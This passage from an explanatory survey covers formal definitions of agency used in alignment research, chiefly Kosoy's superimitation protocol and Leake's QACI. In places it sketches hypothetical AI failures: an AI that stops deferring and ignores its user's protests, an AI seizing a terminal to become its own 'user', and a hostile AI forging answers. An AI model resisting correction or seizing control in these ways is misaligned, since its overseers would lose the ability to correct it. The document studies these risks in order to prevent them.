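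The critic accepted this, and it does answer the objection if the algorithm exists. Nobody has one for an AI that models the real world. Kosoy believes that deep learning has undiscovered theoretical guarantees, so researchers would have to discover and change them, or invent a different method. She also compares the search for a defence to cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack in a vast space of possible attacks. The comparison shows that the variety of possible attacks doesn't by itself make a defence impossible. But cryptographers can prove such results because they have exact definitions of the protocol and of an attack, and computational superimitation doesn't have these yet.

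### An AI that stops deferring

Once the AI is confident it has identified the woman and her goals, it will defer to her only as far as deferring scores well under the utility function it inferred. In 2022 Kosoy listed this among the protocol's main weaknesses. If the AI wrongly concluded that the woman likes buying her tickets late, she could tell it to stop, but it might already have taken her protests into account and so continue.

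Alignment researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Kosoy doubts that corrigibility is a natural concept, so she expects it to be hard to define and build. She thinks some weak versions might be feasible, such as requiring the AI to avoid catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. She also thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger.

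In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy argues that a full superintelligence is easier to align, by this protocol or something like it, than a limited system that does one job and then stops, which is where many researchers would rather start. She argues this because agents and values are natural concepts, so "find this other agent and what they want" should have a fairly short definition. A standard example of a limited task is to make a copy of a strawberry, identical cell by cell, and then do nothing else. No person's goals consist of that, so developers can't define the task by referring to a person's goals. The argument depends on agency having a short and exact definition. If it doesn't, the protocol could produce a misaligned superintelligence, which would be more dangerous than a misaligned limited system.

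### Searching an ordinary world model for agents

In 2022 three participants in a training programme for alignment researchers applied Kosoy's central idea to a system much closer to existing ones. They assumed that powerful AI would arrive soon and would resemble EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Their system first trains a neural network as a world model that predicts its observations. The Agentometer then searches the world model for agents, and a separate classifier recognises the human operator. Another component, the Utiliscope, infers the operator's utility function using Kosoy's 2021 score, which favours simple goals that the operator pursues unusually well. When the inferred goals are good enough, the developers connect a planner that pursues them.

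The hardest step is listing the programs that run in the world a trained network represents, for which Kosoy uses the bridge transform. The network is a mass of numbers, and the three researchers didn't know, even in principle, how to get such a list from it. They also needed to replace the operator's policy with others inside the model, to see how much better she does than chance. One of them wrote afterwards that he understood much more of the motivation for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which solves the problem in theory. Their working example skipped the listing step, because they gave it short lists of possible policies, goals and environments and drew the agent's boundary in advance.

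They ran into some problems that Kosoy's version shares. The Agentometer might score a chess program, a thermometer or evolution higher than a human being, since these have simpler goals and in some cases pursue them better. The scores also depend on the situations in which the AI compares the operator with random policies. If every comparison starts from the present and the operator is about to die, no policy does much better than another. If the AI draws situations from a simplicity prior, most of the weight goes to worlds so simple that we learn little about people from success in them.

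Their design has no counterpart to the agreement conjecture. The network that predicts observations could acquire goals of its own, and so could the learned shortcuts in the planner and the Agentometer. By the end, one of the three had come to see this as the main problem with the approach, and another thought that systems like EfficientZero were unlikely to reach general intelligence. Kosoy's protocol defines the most important step but gives no way to compute it. Developers could train the network in the simpler design, but they would have no definition of what to look for in it.

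### From an informal model to a working system

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the stages the protocol would have to pass through. It would start as an informal model, inspired by mathematics but not rigorous, then become a toy model with exact definitions and completely unrealistic assumptions, and then a model that somebody could conceivably implement in a utopian scenario, for example if all other AI development stopped for a hundred years. In 2023 Kosoy placed the protocol at the informal stage and gave it lower priority than the general theory of agents it depends on. The advances she has listed since then all concern that theory, and none is a formal version of the protocol. They include the proposed solution to monotonicity, which she had considered by far the biggest problem with the framework, and a way to account for computing time.

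The work comes from the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which Kosoy describes in a funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, as a team of two, herself and Appel. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, from sources including the British research agency ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The request was for a year's salary for a third researcher, and it raised nothing. In it, Kosoy calls superimitation "one candidate approach" and lists the group's main subjects as learning from the way complex things are built out of simpler ones, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory includes a talk by Kosoy on "ambiguous online learning", which grew out of the first of these subjects.

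Some researchers doubt that anyone could write the specification correctly. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* challenges its readers to produce a formula for their favourite human. If developers define the user as the agent with access to a certain terminal, the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy's protocol partly addresses this by looking for the user in the period before the AI had any influence. It is harder to answer the post's broader objection that, even if a clean specification exists, unforeseen philosophical confusions could make it very hard to know that one has found it. The post adds that computational superimitation rests on assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question.

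A reader of *the hard core of alignment is robustifying rl* replied that a formula may be unnecessary, because a language model can use a far shorter description in ordinary words. The answer was that further reinforcement learning tends to shift how the model interprets those words, towards whatever earns reward. A formal detector has the advantage that it would not drift in this way, though it could be wrong from the start.

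The post also expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have solved the problem and build a superintelligence. Kosoy, speaking for herself and CORAL but not necessarily for Appel, replied that she does hope to build one from this protocol or a descendant of it, but only once the theory is much further developed. Its assumptions must also reduce to a simple core and fit what physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology have established, and the group must have tested them on smaller systems, using inspection tools derived from the same theory.

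Her last condition is that waiting for stronger evidence is no longer feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree on a pause. CORAL would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work. Without one, she won't promise to wait for academic consensus, which she expects will never come.

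## What the definitions share and where they disagree

Kosoy's protocol relies on one account of what an agent is, and other researchers give different ones. They differ in what somebody has to supply in advance and in what kind of object an agent is:

| Account | Takes as given | An agent is | Test | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games between programs | The players' code and the payoffs | A text or a function | None | Can't find players in a world |
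| Chalmers's rule for running a program | Physical regions, inputs and outputs | A program with interacting parts | Whether the regions affect one another as the program requires | Excludes simulations whose data moves around |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Beliefs about physics and programs' outputs | A program, treated almost as a function | Whether physical facts depend on its outputs | No proof that its agents can learn |
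| Agents and devices | A boundary, possible goals and devices | A system that a goal describes best | Bayes' rule | Depends on the priors |
| Causal test | Variables and experiments on them | A system that adapts to new consequences | Changing what its actions lead to | Depends on the variables |
| Kosoy's agency measure | A policy with inputs and outputs | A policy that simple programs can't match | Program length minus goal and prior | Short planners score low |
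| Oesterheld's formula | Cells, their laws and a prior over goals | Any region, to some degree | What a designer would have chosen it for | Countless trivial regions may dominate |
| Ku's program | Models of particular brains | A decision algorithm that fits a brain | Four criteria, including compression | The criteria can conflict |
| Superimitation | A prior and two thresholds | A high-scoring program close to the AI | Agency score and causal loop | Rests on an unproved conjecture |

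Most of these accounts depend on what a system would do in situations that never arise, but the test of Orseau and colleagues uses only recorded behaviour. The accounts that infer goals, apart from the causal test, also favour simple goals or short descriptions, because otherwise a contrived goal would fit anything. The accounts agree less about particular systems.

### A thermostat, a chess table and a company

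Four of the accounts can be used to judge, at least roughly, whether something other than a person is an agent. Nobody has applied all four to all three of the systems below, so several entries are inferences from the definitions. The chess table is an imaginary list with a perfect move for every legal position.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess table | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Borderline | An agent, if the rival devices are simple | Probably an agent |
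| Causal test | Only together with its designers | Only together with whoever computed it | An agent |
| Kosoy's agency measure | A few dozen bits at most | A fairly low score | Depends on who counts as the company |
| Oesterheld's formula | Wants a certain temperature | Wants to win | Wants whatever it is good at achieving |

The thermostat is a hard case because it is so simple. Under the 2018 test, neither description can do much better than the other. Under Kosoy's measure, the thermostat can't score highly for any goal because its program is too short. The result of the causal test depends on whether the experimenter counts the design process as part of the system.

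The chess table would need more than $10^{40}$ entries. Suppose an observer sees it make 40 moves, each time choosing from 30 legal moves of which three are equally good. In the 2018 formula, the game has a probability of $(1/3)^{40}\times 1/41$ given the goal of winning. If the rival devices are tables that might list any legal move, the game's probability given those devices is $(1/30)^{40}$. The odds that the chess table is an agent are then about $2\times10^{38}$ to 1, even though it is a list of inputs and outputs. If the observer also considers devices that contain a search program, most of this advantage disappears, because such a device has a short description too.

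A company qualifies as an agent most easily. Kenton and colleagues used a firm setting its price as their example of an agent, in contrast to a rock. But calling a firm an agent assumes that somebody has already decided to treat it as one system.

### Behaviour and the way it is produced

If agency depends only on behaviour, the chess table is as much an agent as a program that searches for the same moves. Kosoy's measure gives both the same score because they have the same policy. The score is low because a program that searches every line of play to the end can be short. The rules of chess lengthen both the program and the goal, so they cancel out. Counting computing time makes little difference, because examining $10^{40}$ positions adds only about 133 bits on Kosoy's logarithmic scale.

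The causal test doesn't separate the table from the search program either. Suppose a tournament changes the rules so that whoever is checkmated wins. The table would keep playing moves that lead to checkmating the opponent, but so would a search program with the old rules written into its code. A search program that read the rules from a file would adapt, and so would a larger table with separate entries for every possible set of rules. The test measures how a system responds to a change in consequences, regardless of whether it calculates the response or looks it up.

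Kosoy has considered whether agency and values are purely behavioural. Her original measure seems purely behavioural, since it depends only on a policy. The version for infra-Bayesian physicalism also uses the program's source code, but mainly to locate the agent in the universe. She still concludes that this version is far from purely behavioural, because an agent's policy includes how it uses its own internal computer. In a sense, she writes, the policy reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts".

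If somebody replaced the woman at the terminal with a table of everything she would ever type, the person receiving her messages could not tell the difference. But a table that listed only keystrokes might fail Kosoy's condition that the universe must also run any mental arithmetic attributed to her. An AI that needed to know only which ticket she would choose could use the table, but an AI that needed to know whether she was still there could not rely on her keystrokes.

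Kosoy notes that her condition may be too weak, because it doesn't establish that the calculation causes anything the agent observes. The AI could credit the woman with working out 678 × 987 when only the calculator on Neptune had done so. The condition also requires an interpretation that specifies which calculations are the woman's, and Kosoy suggests that the measure may have to penalise complicated interpretations. Without a penalty, an observer could attribute elaborate thoughts to a simple system, much as Putnam attributed programs to a rock.

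### Agents made of agents

A company consists of people, who are agents themselves. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that alignment research lacks a mathematical theory of systems made up of agents. He compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists and gamblers understood parts of the subject but nobody had a common framework.

Kulveit wants the whole and its parts to be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract does not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants a theory that allows the whole and its parts to have different beliefs and come into conflict. For example, a company might want its employees to be more loyal, or gain agency at their expense. He has no satisfactory rule for when a group counts as an agent. In practice, he asks whether it is useful to predict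 the group by attributing beliefs and goals to it, which usually works for a company but not for a crowd in a shopping centre.

Some of the existing accounts meet his first requirement. Several programs together make a larger program, and in Oesterheld's theory several regions make a larger region. Ku's program does not meet the requirement, because it combines people's utility functions into a compromise without describing the group as an agent. The causal test can stop identifying a company as an agent when the graph becomes more detailed. If the graph has one variable for price and one for profit, the test identifies the company as a single agent. If the graph instead shows a sales manager whose bonus depends on revenue and a factory manager whose bonus depends on costs, the test might identify only the two managers.

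In a review of Kulveit's dialogue, Kosoy doubts that hierarchy is the best way to frame the problem, but agrees that a theory should specify when several agents count as one. In her toy model, which she calls extremely simplistic, a decision by an individual or a group shows intent if some belief and some utility function would make it the single best choice.

Suppose two people each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each can have a reason to toss. For example, one might want to match the other, but believe that the other will play tails if she chooses heads, and heads if she chooses tails. Tossing then gives her a one-half chance of matching, and her other choices give her none. As a pair, though, they can't have a reason to toss both coins. The two tosses produce each of the four possible results with probability 1/4, so the expected utility is the average of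 the four utilities. This can't exceed the utility of the best result, which the pair could have chosen directly. Tossing both coins is therefore never their only best choice, so they have individual intent without collective intent.

If both choose heads, they have collective intent in this model, because they might jointly want two heads. But two strangers who have never heard of each other would have it for the same reason. The goal attributed to them is contrived, like one an observer could attribute to a stone, so the model would need something like the complexity penalty in Kosoy's agency measure. She expects a full theory to include that measure, and thinks the theory of single agents has to come first.

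The question directly affects superimitation. Suppose the woman at the terminal books travel for her employer. She is part of the company, so the company also observes whatever she reads and does whatever she types. Its causal loop with the AI is therefore at least as tight as hers. If the company also scored above the agency threshold, the AI would find two users and discard the true hypothesis. The same could happen with her family, and clearing other people out of the room would not help.

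Kulveit also applies the idea within a single mind. Part of the woman may want to save money while another part wants to reach her sister quickly, and some people suppress one of these parts. An AI then has to decide whether to accept how a person currently settles these conflicts or to weigh the parts more fairly. Kosoy hopes that a theory of when a group forms one agent would still let researchers treat a person as a single agent.

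### Four choices behind every attribution

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, generalises from difficulties like these. It starts from a definition of agency with four conditions and argues that nobody can check any of them without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

1. **The boundary.** An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. With a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which.
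2. **The causal variables.** An agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their causal test can find different agents if the modeller chooses different variables.
3. **What counts as a goal.** A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C can be described as wanting 20°C. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for descriptions that help with prediction.
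4. **What counts as adapting.** An agent must adjust what it does. The chess table adapts if any difference in output counts, since it plays different moves in different positions. If the baseline is its whole rule, it never adapts, because it always makes the same move in the same position.

A system is an agent if it meets the last three conditions within a given boundary, so whether it counts as one depends on all four choices. Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

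The first step differs from the others because someone who draws another boundary may be asking about another system. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and rest their case on the other three conditions as well. A more serious problem is that they call the choices arbitrary. Their examples show only that somebody has to choose, not that all choices are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. If two observers disagreed about the woman's goals because one had drawn the boundary at her muscles and the other at her cortex, neither could translate the other's answer into their own terms.

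### Whether a simplicity penalty removes the choices

Abel and colleagues count Occam's razor among the extra principles an observer must supply. A defender of Kosoy's measure could answer that this principle replaces many choices with one, the choice of universal computer, which changes a score by at most a constant. Contrived goals and priors score close to zero, so nobody has to exclude them by hand.

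A system whose score is far larger than this constant remains an agent when the computer changes. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is 300 bits and the system's two leading goals score 1,000,000 and 999,900 bits. Switching computers could then reverse their order, and an AI that served the system would pursue a different goal. So the penalty can make whether something is a strong agent almost independent of the frame, but what the agent wants can still depend on the frame. For an AI choosing between a crude and a thoughtful version of its user's values, what the user wants matters more than whether the user is a strong agent.

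More evidence doesn't always remove the effect of the choice. In the Solomonoff version of the 2018 test, suppose a device $d$ with prior weight $w_d$ describes a system correctly. For any length of record, Orseau and colleagues give the bound

$$\log\frac{1}{M_d(y\,|\,x)}-\log\frac{1}{d(y\,|\,x)}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w_d}$$

The left side is the total, over the record, of how much worse the whole class of devices predicts the system than $d$ does. If $d$ takes 1,000 bits to describe on one computer and 1,300 on another, the limit is 300 bits higher on the second. That difference doesn't grow with the length of the record, so two observers with different computers will eventually make nearly the same predictions. But because a device can contain a planner, the observers may never agree on whether the system is an agent.

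The penalty also leaves other choices open. Kosoy's measure applies to a policy, which already has inputs and outputs, so the agent's boundary has to be drawn first. One could instead score every possible boundary and penalise the complicated ones, as she suggests for interpretations of an agent's thoughts. If the measure counts computing time, someone must also decide how many bits of program length to count for each doubling of the time.

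An AI with a simplicity prior already has to choose a universal computer to form beliefs, so using the same one to find agents adds no further choice. This is a good defence of the measure for a single AI. But the woman's beliefs don't come from that computer, so she and the AI could still disagree about what she wants.

### Definitions by mechanism

Two recent papers reject the observer's point of view and look for agency in how a system works. Brett Kagan and colleagues argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour is a poor guide to agency because circumstances can hide an ability. For example, the best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards. Systems that behave alike can also work very differently inside.

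They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its input without memory. A Class II system has a memory but processes its input by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes with the system's activity:

$$R_t=\mathcal{T}_t[I_t],\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ is the output and $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the current rule, with random noise left out. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

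They simulated one system of each class and plotted its output against a regularly varying input. A thermostatic switch produced two fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, produced a loop, which shows memory, and retraced it on every cycle. When they added a mechanism that slowly adjusted the memristor's sensitivity, the loop drifted, which shows that its response to the same input was changing.

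The difference between Class II and Class III is less objective than these plots suggest. If we count $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's memory, the two equations together describe a fixed rule acting on a larger memory, which is Class II. The adjustable memristor follows fixed equations in this way. So the classification depends on what the modeller calls memory and what they call a rule, which is the fourth of the choices that Abel and colleagues describe. The sorting is delicate even in the paper's own examples, which put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

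Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that predicting a system as if it had goals doesn't explain what causes its actions. They criticise the causal test and the models of Biehl, Virgo and McGregor, among others. In those models, the agent and its environment are often the same kind of machine, so nothing in the mathematics marks one of them as the agent. Ohmura and colleagues want a mechanism by which a system starts an action itself.

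Their model has two levels. The lower level contains physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in two neural networks, which determine the functions $X$ and $Y$ that the networks compute. The upper level contains a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation, such as $XY=YX$, which requires the networks to give the same result when applied in either order. A feedback mechanism adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation. The sequence changes according to its own law. When it changes, the system has a new equation to satisfy, and the connection strengths start to change. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that changes the sequence with the "I" that begins an action.

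On this account the chess table is not an agent, because nothing in it sets new targets. A company might qualify if its board sets targets by its own procedures and its departments work to meet them. But the sequence of symbols has to be physically stored. If the modeller counts that storage as part of the lower level, a single law covers both levels, and Ohmura and colleagues hold that in such a system the upper level causes nothing. So whether they would call a system an agent also depends on where the modeller puts the boundary between levels. They acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system would determine "meaningful" goals from within.

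These papers could help an AI rule out thermostats and recordings as agents. Neither shows how to work out what a system wants, so an AI that had identified the woman by her mechanism would still not know which ticket to buy.

### Locating a file instead of a person

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", avoids testing for agents. Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, developed it partly in response to PreDCA. Like PreDCA, it relies on the user as she was before the AI existed. But Leake wanted more assurance that the AI would not mistake a nearby fly or the process of evolution for the user, so in QACI the AI looks for a piece of data. A commenter on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* calls a piece of data an easier target than diamonds, because a goal about diamonds would need a definition that works in any physics.

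With the woman at the terminal as the user, the procedure would be:

1. Before anyone starts the AI, her computer generates several gigabytes of random data, and she looks at the file. If it contains only noise, she has nothing to answer. If she found a readable question in it, she would spend up to a week on an answer and save it in a second file with a recognisable signature.
2. The AI's goal is a mathematical formula that refers to the first file. The formula covers many possible universes, finds the file in each, and replaces it with a question such as how to score the AI's possible actions.
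3. The formula follows each altered universe forward to the earliest signed answer.
4. It interprets the answer as mathematics. The answer can be a scoring rule, or it can put a further question to the woman in another simulated week, so that she can pass notes to herself and check her own work.
5. The AI outputs the one action with the highest average score.

She actually finds noise, so the exchange is hypothetical. No computer could carry out these steps exactly, and Leake expects a capable AI to make reasonable guesses about the result, as people guess what a friend would say.

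To find the file, the formula uses pairs of programs. One program, $f$, takes a state of the world $\omega$ and separates it into the file $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. The other, $g$, puts a world back together with a different file $b'$:

$$f(\omega)=(b,\tau),\qquad g(b',\tau)=\omega'$$

$f$ has to find $b'$ in the new world $\omega'$. Pairs of short, fast programs get more weight. Leake and Persson give the full mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

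The file can be identified largely because it is so big. A gigabyte contains 8 billion bits, so a second random gigabyte would match it with a probability of only 1 in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A contrived enough labelling could still "find" the file in Putnam's rock, but the program that did so would have to contain nearly all of the file and would have almost no weight. The woman's answers would count even if she failed every test in this section's tables, so nobody has to infer her utility function, set an agency threshold, or decide whether she ends at her muscles or her cortex.

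The formula still has to find the right copy of the file and change nothing else. If it replaced a backup copy on another disk, the woman would still see noise and never answer. Leake recognises that the definition leaves the two programs a lot of freedom, and considers favouring pairs that produce similar worlds whichever file they insert. It is also unclear how accurately the AI's hypotheses must describe physics for the file to be found in them. The formula could also search for other data, such as a copy of Wikipedia, to help identify the right universe.

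Leake distinguishes accidental errors from hostile ones. A chance match in an unrelated place should add only noise to the average. But another AI, or a distant alien civilisation, could fill its surroundings with forged answers so that the formula finds those instead of the woman's. Taking the earliest signed answer after the question reduces this risk, unless somebody launches a hostile AI during the week. Leake also worries that if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, an alien superintelligence might be able to produce every possible file by brute force, in which case a file's length would give much less protection.

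The signatures are meant to make answers hard to produce by accident, but they require a lot of computation. Leake suggests, as one alternative, accepting only location programs that are themselves "consequentialist agents" trying to find the file in the intended way. The AI would then need a formal test for agents again, this time to find a file.
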